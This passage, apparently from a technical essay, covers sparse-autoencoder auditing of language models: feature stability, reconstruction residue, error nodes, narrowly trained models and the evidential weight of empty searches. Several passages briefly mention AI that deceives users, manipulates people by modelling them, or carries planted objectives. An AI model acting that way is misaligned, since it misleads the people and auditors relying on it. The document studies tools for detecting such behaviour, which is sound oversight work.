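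- The strengths of the atoms present vary over their whole range.
- Training gets reasonably close to the lowest possible loss.

This guarantee is much weaker than the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. If the $i$-th atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, a dictionary of a million features is guaranteed to contain only the first thousand atoms, up to a constant factor. If frequencies fall off as slowly as $1/i$, roughly as word frequencies do, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly complete. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

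Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and again counted two directions as matching at a similarity of 0.7.

The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Of the features in the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different text share the atoms common in both texts. Across pairs of training sets, dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

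Third, if splitting is only a stage, a general feature that disappears as a dictionary grows should come back when the dictionary is large enough to hold both the general concept and its special cases. This happened with a feature for the initial letter "a". In a dictionary with 512 features, it fired on 96% of the inputs starting with "ab". At 2,048, the best remaining feature for "a" fired on only 24% of them, because "ab" had its own feature. At 131,072, a general feature fired on 95% of them, alongside separate features for "ab" and the other letter pairs.

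The general feature may have returned in the largest dictionaries because they allowed 128 active features per text, compared with 32 in the smallest, rather than because of their size. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the general feature no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, each of the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet combines the city with something more specific, and a weaker sparsity penalty might restore a general feature, but no one has tested this on Claude.

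These results conflict with the seed experiments less than they seem to. The 70% figure concerns whether features from small dictionaries, which hold mostly common features, reappear in longer lists. Paulo and Belrose counted every feature, including rare ones, in dictionaries of up to 131,000 features. Both studies found that common features recur more reliably. Also, an embedding summarises a whole text, whereas an auditor of a chatbot usually studies activations on single tokens. Peng and colleagues leave tests on the residual stream to future work.

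The advice to allow more active features is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries for a very small model, Pythia 70M, with three seeds each. With 64 active features, 64% of features recurred in both of the other runs. With 128, the share was 56%. With 256, it was 3%, partly because most features in that dictionary rarely or never fired. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stability fell as the number of active features rose. The theory supports only choosing the right number, which no one knows for a real model.

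### Searching more than one dictionary

An auditor shouldn't rely on a single dictionary if there is a choice. An auditor can train several with different seeds, pool their features and remove near-duplicates. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, the chance that it appears in at least one of five independent runs is 83% ($1 - 0.7^5$). If the chance is 1%, perhaps because the concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size, five runs raise it only to 5%, and training a larger dictionary is a better use of computing power. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes in any case. A smaller dictionary may still have the general "lying" feature that a larger one has split into narrower ones.

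Pooling the dictionaries makes the list much longer and would also increase the number of wrong labels. In the nine-seed experiment, each dictionary had about 11,500 features that appeared in no other. By the strict test, the pool would therefore hold at least 120,000 distinct features, nearly four times as many as one dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues shortened such a pool by keeping the features most likely to reappear, then briefly trained a new dictionary from them. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. This method suits an auditor who wants reliable features to monitor. Discarding the rest would be a mistake in an open search, because a feature that appeared in one run out of ten may be the only feature for a rare concept. It needs more checking before anyone bases a claim on it, starting with which features in the other dictionaries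 fire on the same texts.

Published dictionaries don't always provide independent evidence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them may partly reflect the shared seed.

An auditor who has only one dictionary can still estimate which of its features are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six measurements on a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. A method fitted on Pythia 70M also worked fairly well on GPT-2 Small (77%) after they rescaled the measurements, but no one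 has tried it on a model of the size auditors care about.

Agreement between dictionaries doesn't rule out absorption, because every dictionary is trained to use few features. If the auditor can collect examples of a concept, the best check is to train a probe on them and look for texts where the probe detects the concept but the concept's feature doesn't fire. The features that do fire on those texts probably contain the missing part of the concept.

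## What the reconstruction leaves out

Two dictionaries can agree on every feature and still miss the same part of the activations. An auditor who reads only features never sees this residue, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. It could be noise or include concepts that the model uses but the dictionaries lack.

### Why high explained variance isn't enough

A rare concept hardly affects explained variance. If it occurs on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance there, missing it completely lowers a dictionary's explained variance by only about 0.001 percentage points.

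The figure can also be high because of something no auditor is looking for. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions. These values help to steer the model's attention and can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that they put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models along a single direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

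$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, $w$ is about 0.999. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the rest unexplained.

How much this matters for a published dictionary depends on how its developers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share of the rest is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the overall unexplained share. For Gemma Scope 2, it is typically about twice the overall share, so a dictionary that explains 90% of the variance might explain only 79% of the part an auditor cares about.

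### Measuring the effect on predictions

A more direct test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction, lets the model continue from there, and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The three losses are the model's loss with the activation set to zero, with the activation replaced by its reconstruction, and with nothing changed. Almost any dictionary scores well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. If the normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing raises it to 12.0, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.18 still scores 98.2%.

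In 2024, Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but they considered that score misleading and offered a different comparison. When they inserted the reconstruction at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Some of that drop may come from things the reconstruction wrongly adds, but what it left out at that layer clearly mattered.

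Since then, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has improved the method by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. With the same number of active features, this reduced the damage to predictions by up to 44% in the open models it tested. The gain for GPT-4 might be smaller, because Gao and colleagues had already rescaled each activation to the same length, which removes most of the distortion. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the problem is likely to get worse as models grow.

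A small part of an activation can also have most of the effect on what the model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each token in a model's vocabulary. On average, a small change to the activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later, than an equally small change in any other direction. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which the researchers split the direction for a concept into the part that 16 of these token directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's direction, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, this happened in only 5% of trials.

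The comparison favours the first part, because the researchers built the token directions from their effects on the model's output. Still, a reconstruction could in principle keep over 90% of a concept's variance but lose most of the concept's influence on the output. The researchers did not test whether SAE reconstructions do this.

A dictionary can also use many features to represent a direction that has little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 features for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

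### Predicting the residue

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in what SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting their predictions on about 150,000 activations and testing them on 97,000.

They first looked for the linear map that best predicts the residue from the activation:

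$$e(x) \approx Bx + b$$

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residue, depending on the dictionary. Shi and colleagues summarise this as about half, but caution that it is an average over the activation's coordinates, so it isn't exactly a share of the total.

A small example shows why a linear map from the activation to the residue might work. Activations have three dimensions: grief, parenthood and envy. The dictionary has features for only the first two. If the activation is (1.2, 1.6, 0.9), the residue is (0, 0, 0.9), and a linear map that copies the third number predicts the residue perfectly on every token. If the dictionary also has an envy feature, but one that fires only at strengths above 1, the third number of the residue is 0.9 when envy has a strength of 0.9, and zero when envy has a strength of 2 or is absent. No linear map fits all three cases.

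The linear part of the residue is therefore where an auditor would expect to find concepts that have straight directions but no features yet. It shrank as dictionaries grew, which is what would happen if larger dictionaries learned some of those concepts. The map also appears to do more than correct reconstructions that are slightly too short. If that were all it did, its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

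Engels and colleagues then used a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates to predict the residue's squared length, a single number for each token. The prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variation. Missing concepts would explain this result as well. If their directions are nearly perpendicular and each concept has a fixed strength when present, each adds a fixed amount to the squared length, so a linear prediction can add up the amounts. This result is less specific than the first because it concerns only how much is missing.

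### Larger dictionaries fail in the same places

Third, Engels and colleagues found that a small dictionary's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger dictionary's error well. The larger dictionary mostly reconstructed poorly the same tokens that the small one did.

A small dictionary is enough for an auditor to check whether the reconstruction error is unusually large in, say, conversations about shame. If it is, a larger dictionary will probably reconstruct those conversations poorly too, so finding no feature for a kind of shame is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept than it would be elsewhere. The study did not sort the difficult tokens by subject, so it is not known whether text about people and minds is harder to reconstruct than average.

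After subtracting the linear prediction, Engels and colleagues were left with a nonlinear part. In the middle layers they studied, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. Shi and colleagues give the curve fitted to the total unexplained share for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where $N$ is the number of features:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

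This is 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. Extending the curve far beyond the largest dictionary in the study gives a minimum of 19%, but this isn't a proven limit.

Engels and colleagues suggest that much of the nonlinear part consists of errors made by the SAE, such as wrong strengths for features it has already learned. If so, that part contains few undiscovered concepts. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's residue, where the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit the suggestion, but they are too small to show that the nonlinear part contains no concepts.

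Engels and colleagues also tried keeping the dictionary's directions and choosing the strengths with a slower method. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so an auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise.

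There is some direct evidence that the residue can contain concepts worth finding. The study of reference feature atlases described earlier found planted objectives by training a new dictionary on what a shared dictionary had left unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on clinical text leave a smaller and less linear residue on that text than general dictionaries do. This also suggests that the linear part of a general dictionary's residue includes concepts the dictionary had no room for.

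### Concepts that don't fit one direction

Some concepts may be hard to find because their values lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of a straight line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied several manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. Days of the week again formed a circle, while years formed a helix and colours a bowl-like surface. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly, for example from one colour name to the next.

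A dictionary could represent a manifold in three ways. It could use the same few features for every point, about as many as the dimensions the shape occupies. It could assign separate features to separate stretches. Or it could spread the shape over many overlapping features, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of five designs, with up to 65,536 features, and counted how many features it took to rebuild each shape. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so they concluded that the dictionaries were diluting the shapes. For the manifold of calendar years, most dictionaries had some features that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that fired on years in a particular decade.

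Most of such a concept is therefore in the reconstruction rather than the residue, but it is split across several features. Searching for features with similar directions may not group them. In a test with colours, days and temperatures, grouping features by direction failed, but grouping them by two measures of how they fire together worked. One measure was how often a feature fires when another does. The other was how strongly two features tend to fire together or apart after accounting for all the others.

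Bhalla and colleagues then grouped the features of a whole dictionary by how strongly the activity of one makes another's more or less likely, without using a list of concepts. This method found the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one the researchers had not anticipated, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call this kind of grouping unreliable, because many features are involved in more than one concept.

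### Intensity and closeness

Many social properties come in degrees. Anger ranges from irritation to fury, and two people can be strangers, acquaintances or close friends. Bhalla and colleagues did not test the intensity of an emotion or the closeness of a relationship. The most similar properties in their study are age, formality and political bias, which they list as lines or as one-dimensional.

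If a model represents the intensity of anger along a straight line, a single anger feature could capture it by firing more strongly on fury than on irritation. But the model may represent intensity along a curve, which lets a linear readout pick out the middle of the scale. Suppose calm, irritation and fury have the activations 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line. Any linear readout is highest for calm or fury, so it can't pick out irritation. If the activations are instead (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the second coordinate is highest for irritation. A dictionary might then learn separate features for irritation and fury, and an auditor could mistake them for unrelated concepts. Closeness between people might also need more than one dimension, since affection and familiarity don't always go together.

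An auditor could test this by collecting texts that differ in how close two people are but not in topic or wording, and averaging the activations at each degree of closeness. If the averages lie on a straight line, one direction is enough to represent closeness. If they form a curve that reappears on new texts, the auditor should look for a group of features. Steering along the curve would show whether the model uses the scale.

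### Error nodes in transcoder graphs

A transcoder also leaves a residue, the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction of it. In the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing*, these differences appear as error nodes. The method adds them back and holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the replacement model gives exactly the original output on the prompt being studied. Because this match is guaranteed, it isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

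Error nodes can affect later features and the output, but they have no label. In the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, links lead out of them but not into them. An auditor who follows a strong link back to an error node learns where the influence entered the graph, but not what it represents or what caused it.

Much of the influence can pass through these error nodes. For an 18-layer model, Shi and colleagues report the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid every error node. It was 37% when each layer had its own transcoder and 61% with a cross-layer transcoder of the same total size, which still leaves 39% of the influence passing through at least one error node. Much of the improvement probably comes from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. If every step had the same chance of avoiding an error node, that chance would be about 76% for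 the separate transcoders ($0.37^{1/3.7}$) and 81% for the cross-layer one ($0.61^{1/2.3}$). When researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged the graphs' explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Suppose an auditor traces how a model came to give a patient false reassurance, and finds features for medicine and politeness but none for deception. If half the influence on the reassuring words passes through error nodes, the missing feature is weak evidence that deception played no part. The auditor can find the error nodes with the largest effect and apply a deception probe to the model's real activations at those tokens and layers. Removing one of these nodes and rerunning the replacement model would show whether the reassurance depends on it. To find a concept nobody has thought to probe for, the auditor would need to train a new dictionary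 on the errors.

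## Models and dictionaries trained on narrow material

Almost every language model discussed so far learned from text written by and about people, so it isn't surprising that they have features for grief or flattery. Some researchers want to build AI that knows little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for more work on such systems, partly because they would be easier to audit. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, and people check whether the design looks good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good but isn't, which makes the check less reliable. An accurate psychological model of people would also help an AI manipulate them.

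Narrow training data can still contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about their designers. In principle, an auditor could search a dictionary to check whether a narrowly trained model has learned social concepts. The search would have to cover more than emotions and relationships, because a model trained on no text about people may still represent who produced its data and what mistakes they make.

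### A model trained on Jane Austen

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a language model only on seven works by Jane Austen, about 936,000 tokens. The works are full of courtship, family and money, so the study can't show whether a model learns social concepts from material that isn't about people. It is more useful as a test of how little text a model needs to learn such concepts.

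The model has 12 layers and writes sentences that sound like Austen but often make little sense. Its perplexity was 90.55, which means its next-token predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among 90 tokens. Mahran and Simbeck used the same novels to train two TopK SAEs, one on layer 6 and one on layer 12, each with 3,072 features and 50 active at a time.

They then put together 318 sentences on 11 concepts chosen in advance, including marriage, duty, wealth and class. For each feature that fired strongly and was active on 5 to 100 of the sentences, they took the ten sentences that activated it most. If at least four of the ten belonged to the same concept, they labeled the feature with that concept.

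This is a low threshold. If the 11 groups were equally large, ten random sentences would pass about 9% of the time. The next table shows the six highest-scoring features in each layer. The last column gives the number of features per layer that would get each score by chance if all 3,072 were active on enough sentences to be tested.

| Sentences on one concept, out of ten | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Expected by chance |
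|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | male | 0.0 |
| 7 | female | female | 0.1 |
| 6 | female | female, male, marriage, emotion | 1.8 |
| 5 | female, wealth, marriage (two features) | none in the top six | 26 |

The evidence for gender is good in layer 12, where one feature's top ten sentences were all about men. Two features scored 7 for "female", but their other three sentences were all about men, so they may respond to people of either sex, or to pronouns. Mahran and Simbeck don't report a test that separates gender as a concept from words such as "he" and "her". Most of the layer 6 results could be due to chance. Suppressing the layer 6 features tied to the concepts lowered accuracy on a test by only 0.87%, compared with 10.7% in layer 12.

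The paper's abstract lists class and duty among the concepts it found, but the evidence for them is weak. Duty appears in the top twelve only as the secondary concept of a feature for emotion. Class isn't in the top twelve, and it shared features only with wealth, in layer 12. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that the model spreads class over many features. The model may also be so weak that it hardly learned the concept.

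### Player skill in chess models

Chess records are a better test because they contain no words about people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on the moves of 16 million games between people on Lichess. The training data did not include the players' Elo ratings, but a linear probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3%, so part of the signal was easy to read from the moves without training the network.

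Steering suggests that the model uses this information. Subtracting a direction for skill cut the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the direction raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves lowered the model's estimate of the players' skill, so it predicted weak moves.

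The direction might represent the quality of the moves rather than anything about the player. But if the model uses past moves to predict how well someone will play next, it is estimating a trait of that player, whatever we call the direction. Othello-GPT learned from games made of random legal moves, so there was no player skill to estimate. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a similar difference between an AI trained in a virtual world and one trained on human text and video.

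Nobody has reported finding a feature for player skill in a chess dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on the 8-layer version of this model but scored them only on properties of the board. They used layer 6, where the board is easiest to read, whereas skill is easiest to read in the last layer. An auditor could compare how strongly the existing features activate in games by weak and strong players, but a new dictionary trained on the last layer would be more likely to include a feature for skill.

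A later study, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), came closer to finding features about people. It examined Maia-2, a model that predicts the move a chess player with a given rating would make, including mistakes. It used positions where the model predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. So when Maia-2 predicts a beginner's mistake, it generally still represents the threat that the beginner would miss.

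Jiao and colleagues also trained an SAE and strengthened the features most associated with the relevant chess concept. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it to 16.3%. They selected features only by chess concepts, so their method could not have picked out a feature for "a beginner would overlook this", if the dictionary has one. Such a feature would matter for the proposal to build AI that knows little about people, because Kumar and Garrabrant worry specifically about systems that can infer what mistakes people will make.

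### Laboratory traces in proteins and genomes

Protein and DNA sequences seem even further from social life. Researchers have trained many dictionaries on models of these sequences, but usually judge the features by biological annotations. In a protein model, *InterPLM* (2024) found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts such as binding sites. It also found coherent features that matched no existing annotation, and proposed having a language model label them. An auditor looking for traces of people would start with those unmatched features.

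Few, if any, of the labels for a larger protein model, ESMC, describe such traces. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of one dictionary, in 14 categories. The eleven categories named in the paper, such as structural motifs and catalytic function, cover 16,113 of the features, and none concerns people or the origin of the data. This isn't good evidence that no feature does. For example, researchers often attach a short run of the amino acid histidine to a protein so that they can purify it. A feature for this tag would be a trace of laboratory work, but it could be accurately labelled "histidine-rich segment", which doesn't mention the laboratory. Biohub, which developed ESMC, offers dictionaries with up to 131,072 features, but its documentation, *ESMC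 Sparse Autoencoders*, provides descriptions only for the one that GPT-5 labelled.

The clearest trace of human activity comes from a DNA model. *Decode-gLM* (2025) trained SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer and found features for more than 100 kinds of biological annotation. One was the CMV enhancer, a piece of DNA from a human virus that laboratories use to make genes more active. The model's training data was supposed to exclude viral genomes, and *Decode-gLM* traced the feature to contamination in reference databases. The contamination may have come from laboratory materials, since *Masking recurrent contaminants in reference sequences improves specificity of clinical metagenomic sequencing* found the same enhancer among the contaminants in viral reference genomes and attributed it to sample preparation materials.

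The dictionary revealed something unexpected about the model's training data, but the feature it found responds to a DNA sequence, not a social concept. Nothing suggests that the model represents the people who put the sequence there. Models can learn more about the makers of a sequence when it is man-made. *PlasmidGPT* trained a model on 153,208 engineered plasmids, which are small loops of DNA, and used the model's internal representations to predict which laboratory had made each one. It did not use a dictionary, so it is unknown whether individual laboratories or their habits would have features.

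Other studies of genomes have also covered only biology. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAE features with a model's raw activations on 55 tests of genomic concepts, and the features were more interpretable on 42 of them. None of these studies of chess, protein and DNA dictionaries looked for features about people. Image models are a poor place to look for accidental social concepts because photographs often show people.

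### A narrow dictionary for a broad model

The chess and protein dictionaries are narrow because their models are. A dictionary can also be trained on narrow text even though its model was trained on broader material. An auditor who finds no social features in such a dictionary learns more about the dictionary's training text than about the model.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs for two general-purpose models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. With similar numbers of active features, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries. As mentioned earlier, the part of the activations they left unexplained was also smaller and less linear. They had features for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the examples from Gemma Scope include features for the words "often" and "get".

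*Resurrecting the Salmon* concludes that a domain-specific dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. The evidence doesn't establish this, because some nonlinear reconstruction error remains and a dictionary can miss rare concepts while still having a low average error.

The frequency rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries helps explain both what a dictionary gains from narrow training text and what it loses. Suppose mononucleosis comes up once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 50,000 tokens of medical text. A dictionary with 65,536 live features would almost certainly miss it if trained on general text, but would more likely than not include it if trained on medical text. If the two frequencies were swapped for jealousy between friends, the dictionary trained on medical text would almost certainly miss it and the one trained on general text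 would more likely than not include it, even though the model is the same and represents jealousy just as well.

General text can be too narrow as well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on text like a model's original training data had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did. An auditor can use this effect by training a dictionary on text in which the concepts of interest are common, such as conversations between friends. The auditor's choice of text would narrow the search, but the dictionary would still have to learn the concepts on its own.

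### Choosing the text for a search

The choice of text matters both when training a dictionary and when interpreting it. For example, a model trained mostly on engineering manuals might learn to represent embarrassment from a few forum threads in its training data in which engineers admit embarrassing mistakes. If the auditor trains a dictionary only on the manuals, it will probably have no feature for embarrassment. If the dictionary has one but the auditor collects examples only from the manuals, the feature will never fire, so it will look dead and get no label. Either way, the model would seem purely technical to the auditor, and a larger dictionary or better labels wouldn't help.

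Technical text sometimes describes people, but the social concepts in it are easy to overlook. One of the medical texts in *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes a patient who insists that something is wrong in her head although her tests are normal. It is an example for a Gemma Scope feature labelled as the use of "nothing", "anything" and "something". The label may well be right, but an auditor interested in how the model represents the patient's belief would need to read the other features active on that sentence.

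The auditor can address this by running the model on text about people, even if it will never process such text in use, and looking at which features activate. If the dictionary's reconstruction error is much higher on stories about embarrassment than on manuals, the auditor should train a new dictionary on a mixture of both.

However, a narrow model may respond strangely to any unfamiliar text. A feature that fires on a story about embarrassment might just be responding to short sentences or rare words. The auditor should therefore also try equally unfamiliar text without people in it, such as a description of a landscape. Repeating the test on a network with random weights, as Karvonen and *Decode-gLM* did with their probes, shows how much of the result depends on what the model has learned.

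Stories can't be used to test a chess or DNA model, but the auditor can vary who produced its input. The auditor could compare games played by people with games played by computers, and natural plasmids with engineered ones from several laboratories. If a feature's activation changes with the source of the data while the chess positions or biological functions stay similar, the feature would be a good candidate for representing a trace of human activity.

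Features should be tested on inputs from many sources, because a feature can look clear on some and not on others. Evo 2, a large DNA model, has a feature for prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's own. *LAMBDA* tested this feature across many bacterial genomes. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired in the wrong places. Someone who had looked only at the genomes where it did poorly could easily have dismissed it.

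## What an empty search shows

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for features about grief, shame or friendship, and none of the candidates survives checking. It is tempting to conclude from such an empty search that the model lacks these concepts. For any one concept, that conclusion needs five premises:

1. If the model had the concept, it would represent it as a sparse direction at the layer examined, meaning a direction that is active on few tokens.
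2. The dictionary has a feature for that direction.
3. The feature fires on the text the auditor used.
4. Its label is right.
5. The auditor's filter brings the feature to someone's attention.

If any premise is false, the search can come up empty even though the model has the concept.

### Objections and replies

The premise about directions fails if the concept lies along a curve or if the auditor chose the wrong layer. Sets of features may also not match human concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* measured the similarity of two texts by the number of active features they shared, and this tracked the structure of human concepts less closely than cosine similarity did. The best evidence for the premise comes from Othello-GPT, whose representation of the board looked nonlinear until researchers tested for "mine" and "yours". Other apparent exceptions may also turn out to be straight directions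 when described in different terms, and an auditor can search several layers. But someone had to guess the right terms for Othello, and an auditor who searches in the wrong terms could still miss the concept.

A dictionary often has no feature for a rare concept, as in the London boroughs example. A larger dictionary or more suitable training text can help, but it is hard to choose text for a concept nobody has thought of.

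A search may miss a feature that exists, either because the feature does not fire on some texts that fit it or because the auditor's texts never cover the subject. This is the easiest problem to fix. Adding more varied text usually helps, because a search only needs the feature to fire often enough for someone to notice, not nearly every time as a monitor does.

Wrong labels are common, but a search can tolerate small errors. An auditor looking for grief would still notice a feature labeled "bereavement" or "funerals". The harmful errors are labels that describe a social concept as a pattern of wording, because the auditor would overlook those features. Testing features on new texts can correct such labels, but it is too slow for a whole dictionary.

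The filter is the hardest premise to defend, since nobody reads what it discards. To check it, the auditor can read a random sample of the discarded features. If none of 300 is social, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the discarded features are. But in a dictionary of 131,072 features, 1% is about 1,300.

### How much an empty search should change an estimate

Let $p$ be the auditor's estimate, before searching, that the model has a concept, and let $d$ be the chance that the search finds the concept if the model has it. After an empty search, the estimate becomes

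$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the direction exists at the right layer and the other four premises hold with chances of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each given that the earlier ones hold. Then $d$ is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.30. An auditor who started at 50% should come down only to about 41%. The numbers are invented, but they are not especially pessimistic. The table shows how much better the search would have to be:

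| Chances for the four premises | Concept found if present | 50% estimate falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 30% | 41% |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 (perfect coverage) | 50% | 33% |
| 0.95 each | 81% | 16% |
| 0.987 each | 95% | 5% |

Even with a perfect dictionary, a search can still miss the concept if the auditor gets the text, labels or filter wrong. An empty result is weaker evidence still if the model might not represent the concept as a sparse direction at that layer. If the chance that it does is only 0.8, the first row's search finds the concept 24% of the time and the estimate falls to 43%.

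The auditor's starting estimate affects the conclusion more than the search does. An auditor might reasonably start out 95% confident that a chatbot trained on human writing represents shame, and the first row's search would lower this to 93%. For a protein model, a starting estimate of 5% would fall to about 3.5%.

When a search covers many concepts, finding none of them can be strong evidence that the model doesn't have them all, but it is only weak evidence that the model has none. If a model has ten social concepts and the search misses each independently with a chance of 70%, it misses all ten only about 3% of the time ($0.698^{10} \approx 0.027$). If the model has just one of the ten, the search still misses it 70% of the time.

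### Why the misses tend to come together

The 3% figure holds only if the misses are independent, and they mostly aren't. The search uses the same dictionary, body of text, labelling model and filter for all ten concepts, so a single bad choice can hide all ten. A dictionary trained on text without conversations may lack every concept that arises mainly in conversation. A labelling model that tends to describe wording rather than concepts may do so for all ten features.

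To see how much this matters, keep the same chances but let coverage be all or nothing: with a chance of 0.6 the dictionary has features for all ten concepts, and otherwise it has none of them. The search still finds any single concept 30% of the time. But the chance of missing all ten is now

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

After an empty search, an auditor who started out thinking the model was equally likely to have all ten concepts or none would put the chance that it has them at 29%, not 3%. Real searches probably fall between these cases. Adding concepts to the list barely helps if the search would miss them for the same reason, but a second search with different text, another layer or another method does help.

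### Traits of character with no close feature

Other methods have found directions in models that dictionaries captured poorly. Jiralerspong and Bricken obtained directions for three personas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a dictionary, then compared each with all 131,072 features of their crosscoder. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for the sycophantic persona, 0.35 for the evil one and 0.26 for the one that makes things up.

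These matches are weak, but they are stronger than chance would produce. The closest of that many random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.07. Still, a feature with a similarity of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the persona direction's squared length ($0.38^2$), so an auditor who found it would be looking mostly at something other than the persona direction.

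Judging a dictionary by its single best match can make it look worse than it is. Five perpendicular features, each with a similarity of 0.38 to a concept, could together reach 0.85. Jiralerspong and Bricken rebuilt the sycophantic direction for Qwen from the shared features closest to it in Llama, and steering Qwen with the rebuilt direction produced much the same flattery. The crosscoder had therefore captured much of the concept, but spread across several features. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes a more systematic test, which is to find a small set of dictionary directions whose weighted sum approximates a given concept and count how many are needed.

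Matches also vary a lot between concepts and set-ups. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares 17 concepts with Gemma Scope at the layers where its method located them, and reports best similarities of 0.51 to 0.84. It too says that one concept usually spreads over many features.

### Harmful intent in Google DeepMind's tests

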